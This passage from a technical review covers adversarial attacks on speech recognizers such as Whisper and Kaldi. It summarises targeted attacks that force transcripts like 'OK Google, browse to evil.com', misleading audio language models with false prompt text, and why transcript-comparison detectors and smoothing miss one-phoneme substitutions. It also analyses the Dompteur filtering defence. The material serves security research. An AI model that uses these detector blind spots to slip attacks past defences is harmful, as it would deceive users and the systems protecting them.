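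Whisper also makes one-phoneme errors without an attack. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026) reports "zit" for "sit" and "bad" for "bat" in speech with strong echoes. Both errors change only the voicing of a consonant. "Zit" is much rarer than "sit", so Whisper's knowledge of common words did not prevent the first error. The examples come from eight of the worst recordings, which the researchers checked by ear, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

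Measuring how well Whisper distinguishes words that differ by one phoneme requires sentences that suit both words equally. The word list in *I Know You're Listening* (2025) has sentences such as "The word on the sign was pill" and "There was confusion between cup and cop in their speech". These sentences barely favor either word in a pair, so Whisper's choice depends mainly on the sound.

Recognizers built on large language models can use much broader context. According to *How to Recognize New Words* (2026), hints such as "Pacific Rim" can lead the recognizer to choose "Far East" over the similar-sounding "forest". The paper gives this as an illustration and does not measure how often it works. The same ability could correct "con" to "can" in a sentence about cans, but it would not help with "cap" if the rest of the conversation suited both "cap" and "can".

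Relying on text can also cause errors. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), researchers gave language models that accept audio a false written description of each recording. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy in answering questions about the recordings fell from 87.5 to 1.5 per cent. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls this reliance on text over sound a central weakness of these models. The result suggests that someone who controls the prompt could mislead the model without changing the recording. Because the false descriptions came from the prompt, the result does not show how the models would choose between "can" and "con".

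### Targeted attacks on Whisper

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked Whisper soon after its release to test whether the model, which copes well with ordinary background noise, also resists noise computed to cause errors. For their targeted attack, they adapted Carlini and Wagner's white-box method and tried to make nine versions of Whisper transcribe 17 audiobook recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

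The attack succeeded on 13 to 17 of the 17 recordings with the four English-only versions, and on 9 to 14 with the five multilingual ones. It succeeded on all 17 with an ordinary Transformer recognizer that Olivier and Raj tested for comparison. The multilingual versions seem somewhat harder to attack, but each recording counts for almost six percentage points, so small differences mean little. The loudness figures are unclear, because Olivier and Raj say they counted only attacks with speech more than 30 dB above the noise, yet they report averages of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for the two largest multilingual versions.

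White noise with as much energy as the speech raised the largest version's word error rate from 1.6 to 32.6 per cent. Their untargeted attack raised it to 34.1 per cent using computed noise with a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy.

Olivier and Raj used the same target sentence throughout, so they did not test same-class substitutions or any other small change. Changing "can" to "cap" should be easier than their attack in one respect, because they found the first token of the transcript especially hard to change, and in "he dropped the cap" the first token is already correct. But Whisper's decoder may be less likely to output a word that fits the sentence badly, and they did not measure this.

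They also attacked the step in which a multilingual Whisper model identifies the spoken language. When the medium-sized model was made to identify the wrong language, its word error rate rose above 100 per cent for Armenian and Lithuanian (this is possible because extra words count as errors). The output was mostly a meaningless mix of two languages, which a reader would notice at once. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) describes a related weakness that occurs without an attack: when a recording switches language, Whisper large-v3 tends to omit or translate the part that isn't in the language it identified.

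### Why a one-word change is hard to detect

Some detectors transcribe a recording twice, once as received and once after slight processing, such as adding noise or compressing it. Computed noise is often fragile, so the processing may destroy its effect and bring back the original words. A large difference between the two transcripts is therefore a sign of an attack.

If an attack turns "he dropped the can" into "open the front door" and processing the audio restores the original, the transcripts from before and after processing differ by four words. If the attack only turns "can" into "cap", they differ by one. To catch the second attack, the detector has to flag a single changed word, but processing also changes words in ordinary recordings.

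Olivier and Raj's figures give an idea of how often. They tested a defence called randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to every recording before Whisper transcribes it. On unaltered speech, the lighter of their two settings raised the base version's word error rate from 3.4 to 9.6 per cent, so the noise changed the result for at least 6.2 words in every 100. If these changes were spread evenly, the share of ten-word sentences with at least one would be

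1 − (1 − 0.062)¹⁰ = 0.47

A detector that used this noise and treated any changed word as a sign of attack would flag nearly half of ordinary ten-word sentences. The real share is probably lower, because errors cluster in difficult recordings, but it would still be too high for most uses. Requiring two changed words would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss the change from "can" to "cap".

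Comparing the transcript of the first half of a recording with the start of the full transcript can also miss an attack that changes only a late word. In "he dropped the cap", only the last word is wrong, so the words from the first half can match in both transcripts even if cutting the recording destroys the attack.

Smoothing can also be used as a defence without any comparison. Against the stronger version of the untargeted attack, it reduced the base version's word error rate from 90.3 to 35.6 per cent. But it nearly tripled the errors on ordinary speech, and some of the new errors could be the one-phoneme confusions that an attacker wants. More noise made the results worse with and without an attack.

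### Making the noise audible with Dompteur

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, accept that attacks will sometimes succeed and try to ensure that people can hear them. Earlier attacks hid their noise where speech masks it. Dompteur, a modified version of Kaldi, removes those parts of the sound before recognition:

M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

S is the level of the sound at time n and frequency k, and H is the hearing threshold there. Multiplying the sound by M deletes everything at or below the threshold. Raising Φ also deletes some sound that people can hear. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

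Ordinary Kaldi uses sound that people can't hear. When Eisenhofer and colleagues removed that sound, its word error rate rose from 5.90 to 8.74 per cent. They trained a version of Kaldi on the filtered audio so that it would learn to recognize speech without the inaudible sound.

The researchers then attacked Dompteur with a method that accounts for both filters. The attackers had full access to the recognizer and no limit on loudness. They aimed to make it transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report".

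| Recognizer | Word error rate on ordinary speech | Successful attacks out of 50 | Average level of speech above noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without hiding | 5.90% | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with hidden noise | 5.90% | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 6.68% | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 | −15.6 dB |
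| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 | – |

A negative level means the noise has more energy than the speech. Removing only inaudible sound (Φ = 0) stopped none of the attacks, but it made their noise louder. Stronger filtering stopped most of them but caused more errors on ordinary speech. The paper's headline result, that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average, compares the second row with the sixth, so it depends on only two successful attacks. The rows above the sixth show the same trend with many more successful attacks.

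These results may not carry over to a change of one phoneme. In another experiment, Eisenhofer and colleagues found that attacks needed more noise as the target text had more phonemes per second, up to about 12. An attacker who wants "he dropped the can" transcribed as "he dropped the cap" might need to change only a brief stretch of sound, and the change could be quiet even if audible.

If listeners also heard "cap", they would have no reason to suspect an attack. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' listening test with 355 participants, attacks on Dompteur were easy to tell from unaltered recordings. But the participants rated sound quality rather than reporting which words they heard, and the attacks they judged replaced a whole sentence.
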